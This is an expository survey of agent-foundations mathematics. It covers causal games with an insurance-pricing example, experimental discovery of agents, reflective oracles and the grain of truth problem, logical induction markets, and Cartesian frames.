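The paper's larger example is a proposal by a British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to stop insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. In a model with two home insurers, new customers pay £206, which is what the policy costs to provide, and renewing customers pay £244. Switching costs most customers £38, and the other 28% never switch. After the ban, one insurer charges all its customers £288 and the other charges £250, because they earn more by exploiting customers who never leave than by attracting new ones. The average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also makes switching free, everyone pays £224 and is £20 better off than before the ban. The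 paper describes the model as highly simplified and acknowledges that the pre-policy intervention here amounts to solving a slightly different game, so ordinary game theory could have produced the same numbers.

Later work has relaxed two of the framework's assumptions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows interventions that only some agents know about, such as a lottery that only one of two competing employers has heard of. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, extends the diagrams to agents who disagree about which game they are playing. Incentive tests are harder for several agents than for one, partly because information can hurt a player when the others know she has it, whereas it never hurts an agent acting alone.

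### Finding the agents

These diagrams assume that the modeller already knows which variables are decisions and who makes them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanism nodes to find this out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

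The method takes two variables at a time, including mechanism nodes, and holds everything else fixed. It changes one of the two and draws an arrow if the other responds. Suppose a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts to go left. Its decision rule therefore depends on where the cheese usually is. It also depends on how slippery the ice is.

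The algorithm then separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to remove, and the mouse still adapts to changes in how it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese as a utility and the mouse's choice as a decision. Finally, it assigns decisions linked to the same utility to one agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always play best responses and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in ways the agents can learn about. These assumptions are hard to meet outside a simulation.

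The method succeeds on actor-critic learning, a common design in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor follows its advice. If a modeller treated the actor as a passive component and the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, the single-agent test would find no incentive to influence the environment or the reward, although the whole system is trying to influence both. Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. The algorithm finds that the actor's rule responds to changes in what it gains from following the advice, and that the critic's rule responds to changes in the environment. It therefore identifies two agents with different goals, so a single-agent test does not apply. If the modeller instead treats the pair as one agent, the test finds both incentives.

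The algorithm gives the wrong answer for assistance games. Because the human and the robot share a utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. In the drinks robot example, this agent would know the owner's taste when it chooses a mug but have forgotten it when it makes the drink. The theorem assumes that separate agents have separate utilities, which excludes one of the main models in safety research. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a test based on sufficient recall might tell such agents apart.

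The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility, the algorithm labels its direct causes as utilities instead. The experiments can be used to find agents only within a description the modeller has already chosen, which limits how far mechanism nodes can weaken the Cartesian boundary.

Mechanism nodes also exposed a weakness in the earlier incentive analysis, which shares an author, Tom Everitt, with this paper. The redesigned recommender is safe only if its click model has not learned from users whom earlier posts influenced, but the ordinary diagram is the same either way. If the model did learn from such users, the diagram with mechanism nodes has an extra arrow, because a change in how posts affect people's opinions then changes the model's predictions. The recommender adapts its choice of posts to that change, so by the paper's definition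 it is trying to influence those opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

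## Reflective oracles

Causal games assume that each agent plays a best response to the others, but they don't specify how an agent could work one out while the others are doing the same calculation about it. In Matching Pennies, two programs that each try to predict the other by running its code never finish. Even a better method of prediction fails if programs can call it and it always gives a definite answer. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can have access to its own source code, so it can obtain a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite.

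More computing power lets a player model weaker players, but two equally strong players still can't fully model each other. Computability theorists often imagine an oracle, a device that answers in one step questions that no program can settle. A halting oracle, for instance, reports whether a given ordinary program will eventually finish. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that a player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but not programs that also have a halting oracle, because one of those could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

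### An oracle for the programs that use it

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A query is a pair (*M*, *p*), where *M* is a program that returns 0 or 1 and *p* is a fraction between 0 and 1. While it runs, *M* may flip coins and call the oracle. The question is whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. An oracle is reflective if, for every such program that finishes with probability 1,

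- it always returns 1 when the probability that *M* returns 1 is above *p*, and
- it always returns 0 when that probability is below *p*.

If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may return either answer at random. Separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

Suppose *M* calls the oracle on (*M*, ½) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability *x*, then *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were above ½, the oracle would always return 1, so 1 − *x* would be 0. If 1 − *x* were below ½, the oracle would always return 0, so 1 − *x* would be 1. Only 1 − *x* = ½ is consistent, so the oracle returns 1 with probability ½. If *M* uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − *x* = 0.7, so the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.3.

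That settles one program. A reflective oracle needs consistent answers for every program at once, and the proof that one exists uses a fixed point. Imagine a list that contains a guess at how often each program returns 1, and a guess at how often the oracle returns 1 on each query. The following rules correct the list:

- If a program's next step is a coin flip, its new number is the average of the numbers for the two programs it could turn into, weighted by the coin's odds. An oracle call works in the same way, with the oracle's listed probability as the odds.
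- If a program halts, its new number is whatever it returned.
- The oracle's new number for (*M*, *p*) is 1 if the number for *M* is above *p*, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

Because the last rule allows a choice, each list has a set of possible corrections. A list that is among its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a list exists if each set of corrections is convex and the corrections have no gaps as the list varies. Randomising at the threshold closes the gap. Without it, the oracle's number would jump from 0 to 1, and the self-contradicting program would have no consistent value. Since the list is infinitely long, Fallenstein and colleagues used Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

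### Why the players reach a Nash equilibrium

A player in this theory is a program that makes a single oracle call. Suppose it can choose action 1 or action 0, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The designer writes a comparison program *E* that returns 1 with probability

½ × [payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0 + 1].

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the player calls the oracle on (*E*, ½) and takes the action matching its answer. To find the payoffs, *E* has to run the opponent's program, but that program is also just one oracle call, so it finishes at once and there is no infinite regress.

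In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and a win be worth 1, and suppose the first player wins if the coins match. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Heads earns the first player *b* on average and tails earns 1 − *b*, so the first player's comparison program returns 1 with probability *b*. The second player's returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If *b* were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so 1 − *a* would be 0 and the second player would always choose tails. But then *b* would be 0, a contradiction. A value of *b* below ½ also leads to a contradiction, so *b* must be ½, and similar reasoning shows that *a* is ½ too. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players reach it even though neither program contains a coin flip, because the oracle supplies the randomness.

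Fallenstein and colleagues proved this for any number of players with finitely many actions. Players built this way are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries, and some reflective oracle produces each equilibrium of a game. Conversely, for a suitable finite set of queries, they constructed an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers, so any method of finding equilibria can find those answers.

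### The grain of truth problem

These players know the game and each other's programs, but people and machines usually have to learn about one another as they go. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each one plays a best response to their beliefs and gives positive probability, called a grain of truth, to what the others really do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

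It is easy to construct a small set of strategies that also contains the players' best responses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes the strategy that never defects first. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is also one of these strategies. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. MIRI's example is a player who thinks that the opponent will probably always defect but might be playing tit for tat. The best plan may then be to defect until the opponent cooperates and play tit for tat afterwards, which is not in the set. Adding that plan can create a need for yet another.

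AIXI has the same problem on the largest scale, because an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the problem is worse than a shortage of examples. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate his result, no class of strategies for repeated games like Matching Pennies can have all of these properties:

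- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- For every randomised strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised one takes with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

### A class that contains its own best responses

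*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the class of everything that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. Some programs never finish on some inputs, which leaves part of the probability unassigned, so the oracle assigns the rest. Another program can recover the completed probabilities by binary search, querying the oracle with a threshold of ½ first, then ¼ or ¾, and so on.

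They then showed that the class also contains the Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of all its hypotheses that a learner uses to make predictions, and an optimal policy for any environment in the class. A program with the oracle can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but this can never confirm that two values are exactly equal. So the policy calls the oracle once on a program that compares the values, as in Matching Pennies. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. A learner with beliefs over the whole class can therefore meet another such learner and still have a grain of truth.

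Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class lacks the property about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about the *t*-th program in a list of all programs and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action this strategy would never take.

A grain of truth is not enough when the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and either could win every round by adjusting to the other. But each began with a strong belief that any departure from its pattern would lead to zero reward forever. Both players gave the truth some probability,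 but they never discover it because neither departs from its pattern.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Eventually it tries actions that are not optimal under the hypothesis it considers most likely. Leike and colleagues proved that if every player does this in any computable game, then for any margin ε, the probability that each is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made.

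### What the later papers added

Leike and colleagues also suggested that Bayesian players who know the game would converge without Thompson sampling, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully state or prove this. They supply the missing construction, a single strategy in the class that gives any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it. The program for this strategy contains its own source code and uses the oracle to look up its own earlier probabilities. Players with beliefs of this kind eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues also correct the earlier claim that players must know that their opponents are Bayesian.

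The result is surprising because a Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise, yet impatient players in repeated Matching Pennies end up choosing heads about half the time. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that this should almost never happen. After adding a tiny random real number to each payoff, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise and can't all predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs. The oracle also decides how to complete the programs that don't halt, which gives it enough influence over a player's beliefs to make the two values exactly equal.

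They extended the oracle from yes-or-no outputs to any finite set of actions and observations, and applied it to an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Google researchers later built a theory of embedded agents on the same idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In his announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth describes the paper as mostly spelling out definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper had left implicit.

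Reflective oracles are also useful outside games. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, weights hypotheses by the length of their shortest description. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary version can fail to learn the copying rule, although a normalised version learns it. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such rules, including probabilistic ones.

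The proof uses a hypothesis in the predictor's class that refers to the predictor itself. This hypothesis follows the copying rule where the rule applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts elsewhere. The predictor must do almost as well as every hypothesis in its class, and this one differs from it only on the bits the rule covers, so the predictor's forecasts on those bits must approach the rule's. The expected sum of the predictor's squared errors on those bits is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the rule's shortest description, plus a constant.

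### The new part, and its limits

Most of this theory comes from established fields, including Turing machines, Kleene's theorem, Kakutani's fixed points, Nash equilibrium, Thompson sampling and Solomonoff's weighting. Game theorists had also already posed the grain of truth problem. The MIRI researchers added one short definition, of an oracle that gives consistent answers about programs that call it. This invented object solved an open problem in game theory, so game theorists have to learn the definition but already have a reason to care about the question.

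The players in this solution can't be built exactly, because no reflective oracle is computable. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. Their program guesses answers to the first *k* queries, checks them by running the programs involved for *k* steps, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists. It backtracks to each *k* only finitely many times, and after that, later guesses only refine the earlier ones. But the program doesn't indicate when the backtracking is over, so nobody can tell how close a guess is to the oracle's answer. The theorems also don't specify how quickly an approximation would become good enough.

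The players must also share one oracle. In the earlier example, a robot makes tea or coffee while its owner fetches lemon or milk. One oracle leads them to tea with lemon and another to coffee with milk. Players who share an oracle never end up with tea and milk, but only because the oracle fixes their equilibrium before they meet. Two real systems that approximated different oracles would have no such guarantee. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

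The grain of truth problem also matters for assistance games. A robot that infers a person's reward function has to predict someone it can't simulate exactly, and if she is learning about the robot too, her behaviour depends on her model of it. Bayesian guarantees would need each to assign nonzero probability to how the other actually behaves. The coordinator reduction avoids the problem by planning both policies together. The learning algorithms of July 2026 avoid it by prescribing what both players run, but a designer can do that only for the robot.

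Kalai and Lehrer's condition is only sufficient for convergence, though. A robot without a grain of truth may still learn enough to be useful, as the imperfect player models did in the Lunar Lander experiment.

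## Logical induction

A program can compute a logical inductor, unlike a reflective oracle. A logical inductor models an agent in a very common position, where the answer it needs follows from what it already knows but it hasn't had time to work the answer out. Garrabrant and colleagues asked what probabilities such an agent should hold in the meantime.

### The digit of pi

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved or disproved. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. But the theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, this can be proved, and in logic every statement implies a provable one. So "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If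 the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning requires her to give it probability zero. A reasoner who obeys the rules must therefore give every provable sentence probability one from the start, a requirement known as logical omniscience.

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be consistent with one another, which is the standard an agent with unlimited time should meet. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the rule about implications apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but he left open what she should believe before then. Daniel Garber speculated in 1983 that a solution would also help explain how old evidence can support a new theory, as the long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity.

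### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a process that publishes a growing, finite list of theorems. On day *n*, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove in at most *n* characters. A market runs alongside this process and gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%.

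A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. It must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the order. On day *n* the program must run in time polynomial in *n*.

Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so the value of their shares is never settled. A trader's holdings are therefore valued in every "world" that remains possible. A world marks each sentence true or false, and it remains possible if the theorems published so far have not ruled it out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all remaining worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

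Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100. On day 99 the trader is down $49.50 in the worst remaining world. From day 100 the sentence is true in every remaining world, so the trader is up $50 that day and $500 on day 1,000. The market is not a logical inductor, because the trader's losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains have no limit. If the price instead rises to $1 on day 200 and stays there, the trader's profit stops at $99.50. In that case the trader has not exploited the market, because the criterion forbids only mistakes that let a trader's profit grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

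A trader can also profit from sentences that can't be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, they are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved.

### How to set prices that nobody can beat

The prices depend on what the traders do, and what the traders do depends on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues first solve this for a single trader whose strategy the market knows in advance. Take any set of prices *V*, and let *T*(*V*)[φ] be the number of shares of sentence φ that the trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative. Then adjust each price:

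new price of φ = max(0, min(1, *V*(φ) + *T*(*V*)[φ])).

This adjustment raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. It is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world. A computer can find a close approximation by trying sets of fractions until the trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. The trader's total gains over all days then stay below $1.

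To deal with all traders at once, the algorithm combines them into one. It works through a list of every polynomial-time trader and makes copies of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any remaining world. A "trading firm" then places the weighted sum of all their orders:

firm's order = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−*k*−*b*) × (order of trader *k* with budget *b*).

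Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the calculation stays finite. The weights shrink so quickly that all the copies together can never lose the firm more than $2.

Suppose that some trader on the list could exploit the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the rest, so it would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the firm's gains below $1. So no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

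The firm's order usually combines conflicting views. For example, ignoring budgets, an optimist with weight ½ might buy one share of a sentence at any price, while a sceptic with weight ¼ sells 4*p* shares when the price is *p*. Their combined order is ½ − *p* shares, so the price settles at 50 cents, where their weighted trades cancel. If the process later refutes the sentence, the optimist loses money, which leaves less in its budgets and reduces its influence on later prices.

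### Convergence

Every sentence's price settles to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing without ever holding more than one share.

The limiting prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. Theorems end at 1, refutable sentences end at 0, and if two sentences are mutually exclusive, the price of "A or B" ends at the sum of their prices. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and each later share at half the previous price. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and in some world consistent with the axioms every one of them would be worth $1.

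These results all concern the limit. Other methods of assigning probabilities to sentences, including one that Abram Demski published in 2012, also have consistent limits, so the case for logical inductors rests mostly on how their prices behave at finite times.

### Patterns of theorems

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Sentence *n* states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. Each sentence is easy to write down, and running the program proves it, but each run takes far longer than the one before. A logical inductor's price for sentence *n* on day *n* tends to 1 as *n* grows, even if the proof of sentence *n* doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ or much later.

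The argument again uses a trader. It buys one share when the price of the current sentence is 90 cents or less, waits for the proof, collects at least 10 cents of profit, and only then looks for the next bargain, so it never has more than 90 cents at risk. The waits can become extremely long, but the criterion sets no deadline, so the trader's profits would grow without limit if such bargains kept appearing.

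The theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. It does not cover a provable sentence that fits no such pattern, and it doesn't give the day the prices become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

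### Sequences that look random

Some sequences mix true and false sentences with no usable pattern. For example, let sentence *n* be the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with *n* that nobody could compute the digit by day *n*. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if, for every efficient way of selecting infinitely many of its sentences, including ways that use the market's own prices, a long-run fraction *p* of the selected sentences are true. The price of sentence *n* on day *n* then tends to *p*. The market therefore prices the sentences about pi at about 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can predict these digits.

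A more general theorem, on calibration, implies that about 80% of the sentences a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents on their day turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit decides whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But each new block makes up about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging between nearly all and nearly none. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

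### The market's beliefs about itself

Because the sentences can describe computer programs, they can also describe the market itself. For example, there is a sequence of sentences of the form "on day *n*, the price of this theorem will be between 60 and 70 cents". As *n* grows, the market's price on day *n* for the *n*th sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, except when the theorem's price is within a small margin of 60 or 70 cents. That margin shrinks to zero over time.

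Self-reference could turn this into a contradiction. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. At any price below 80 cents, the share is worth $1 and traders should buy. At 80 cents or more, it is worthless and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. But their strategies must be continuous, so they pass through a point at which the trader does neither, and a stable price exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price tends to 80 cents as *n* grows, and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. A reflective oracle avoids the same contradiction by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

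The price of "the market's axioms are consistent" similarly has a limit below 1, because by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove their own consistency. But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price of "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as *n* grows.

### What was old and what was new

Much of this has precedents. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had already called for a weaker "no Dutch book" condition that people with limited time could satisfy, under which no bookmaker could in practice be sure of a profit from them. The weighted list of traders resembles Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used prediction markets as a learning algorithm in 2012. Setting prices against a known trader resembles the "defensive forecasting" of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, who showed in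 2005 that a forecaster can choose probabilities so that a given continuous betting strategy never gains.

The new part is the criterion, which limits the bookmakers, called traders, to polynomial time and values their bets in the worlds consistent with what has been proved so far. Traders also don't have to predict the data, as each of Solomonoff's hypotheses does. A trader may only bet against differences in price between a sentence and its double negation.

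Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence for the logical induction criterion, since most of the ten came from people with no stake in it. One of the remaining five, proposed by Gaifman, requires confidence in a general claim to approach certainty as the reasoner checks every case. No computable method can satisfy this and still have consistent limiting beliefs.

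*Logical Induction* also acknowledges that it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical omniscience. Unlike the grain of truth problem, it had no agreed test for a solution. Readers therefore have to judge whether the paper's criterion is the right one as well as whether its proofs are correct.

### Running time and missing bounds

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it tests each candidate set of prices in every combination of truth values, and 100 sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal and compare the algorithm with Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but anticipated practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts.

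Faster computers would not supply the missing guarantees, because no program can predict how long a logical inductor's price for a theorem will take to get close to $1. Suppose a program could. For any sentence, it would give a day after which the price must stay above 99 cents if the sentence is provable, another day for 99.9 cents, and so on. You could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against these thresholds. If the sentence is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the price will eventually be below one of the thresholds after the corresponding day. But deciding provability is impossible for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs.

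The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day, either. By another of the paper's theorems, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if every sentence is priced at zero on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped to help designers build reliable AI systems by relating practical approximations to an ideal that provably behaves well. The theorem weakens this use, because a designer who proved that a system satisfied the criterion would still know nothing about its beliefs on any given day.

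*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, identifies two further gaps. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. An upper limit would be valuable for safety because it could show what a system cannot work out.

Some of the slowness comes from the choice to use polynomial-time traders in the definition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that this choice is not essential. A market with weaker traders would run faster but detect fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying this in a narrow domain, with very fast traders and approximate prices, and left open whether it would work.

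### From beliefs to decisions, and later work

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but makes no decisions. It can't focus on the sentence that matters for a choice, such as a single conjecture. It also gives no guarantee about what would follow if a refuted statement were true. This gap affects a deterministic agent, because its own program provably won't take any of the actions it considers except one.

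*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. Its hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. In this theory, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that keep their promises of high reward. For example, a hypothesis might recommend betting that distant digits of pi are not 7s and promise 90 cents a bet. If the bets pay that much on average and nothing else pays more, the agent keeps betting. If they pay less, it stops relying on the hypothesis but still tries it occasionally.

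This theory also suits games, where other players may predict what an agent will do. The environment then contains a description of the agent, and assuming that the agent knows every logical truth leads to contradictions. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and prove a folk theorem about the strategies their agents can converge to. Folk theorems describe the range of outcomes that players can sustain.

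*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) approaches self-prediction with a "reflective universal inductor", which, despite its name, is closer to a reflective oracle than to the market used in logical induction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the limits of computable inductive logics. It extends the axioms of arithmetic until they settle every sentence, then gives each sentence probability 0 or 1. The resulting probabilities are consistent, and a program can approach them in the limit. A program can also approach a logical inductor's limiting prices, but those prices leave undecidable sentences uncertain.

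Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as a way for programs to judge one another. His example is FairBot, a program that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but a FairBot that finds no proof has no intermediate degree of confidence to act on. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "this opponent will cooperate" while the search for a proof continues. The open problem Levine poses at the end of that discussion is about the length of the proofs FairBots need and does not involve logical inductors.

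## Cartesian frames

Reflective oracles and logical inductors change what an agent can predict or believe, but neither addresses where the agent ends and its world begins. Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, took up that question in a series of forum posts beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020). A Cartesian frame still separates an agent from an environment, but the same set of possible worlds can be described by many such frames.

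### Reading a table of worlds

Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is a set of options for the agent, *E* is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function that maps each pair of options *a* in *A* and *e* in *E* to a world *a* · *e* in *W*. A small frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and a world in each cell.

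Suppose a traveller packs the night before a trip, with or without an umbrella, and the next day brings rain or sun:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | *ur* | *us* |
| **No umbrella** | *nr* | *ns* |

The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent the set if some row lies entirely outside it. If she can do both, she controls it. The traveller controls whether she has an umbrella, because one row contains only worlds with an umbrella and the other only worlds without. She can ensure that she stays dry (the set {*ur*, *us*, *ns*}) by packing the umbrella. But she doesn't control whether she stays dry, because she can't prevent it if the day is sunny. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

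Observation takes a little more work. The agent observes whether the world is in a set *S* if, for any two of her options *a*₀ and *a*₁, she also has an option that gives the same world as *a*₀ when the result is in *S* and the same world as *a*₁ when it isn't. The traveller has no option that amounts to "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none", so she doesn't observe the rain. If she looks out of the window before leaving, her frame has four rows:

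| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | *ur* | *us* |
| **No umbrella** | *nr* | *ns* |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | *ur* | *ns* |
| **Umbrella only if it is sunny** | *nr* | *us* |

Combining the rain cell from any row with the sun cell from any other gives a row that is also in the table, so she observes whether it rains. She can now also control whether her umbrella matches the weather.

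In a frame, whether the agent observes something follows from which options she has, and the definition includes no sensors, signals or list of observations. Garrabrant wanted to derive inputs and outputs from the agent's options so that they would depend less on where someone draws the agent's boundary. For example, when a person speaks, her output might be the movements of her mouth or the words. The choice makes no difference in a frame, because the theory is about which facts she can make true, and these include facts about both.

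The definition of observing is strict and gives some odd results. If the traveller at the window loses the option of carrying an umbrella only when it is sunny, which nobody would want, she no longer observes the rain, even though one of her three remaining rows still requires her to look outside. Someone with only one option observes everything, because she has no two options to switch between. Garrabrant also adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the traveller is born. She then controls nothing, since every row contains the meteor world, yet she counts as observing whether it strikes. She can still ensure that she has an umbrella if there is no meteor, and deleting the column, which is called "assuming", restores her control.

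An agent provably can't observe anything it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose *S* is controllable. Then for some environment option, one choice *a*₁ leads into *S* and another choice *a*₀ leads outside it. To observe *S*, the agent would need an option that copies *a*₀ if the result is in *S* and *a*₁ if it isn't. Under that same environment option, the result can't be in *S*, because it would then be *a*₀'s result, which is outside *S*. It can't be outside *S* either, because it would then be *a*₁'s result, which is inside. So the agent has no such option, and *S* isn't observable.

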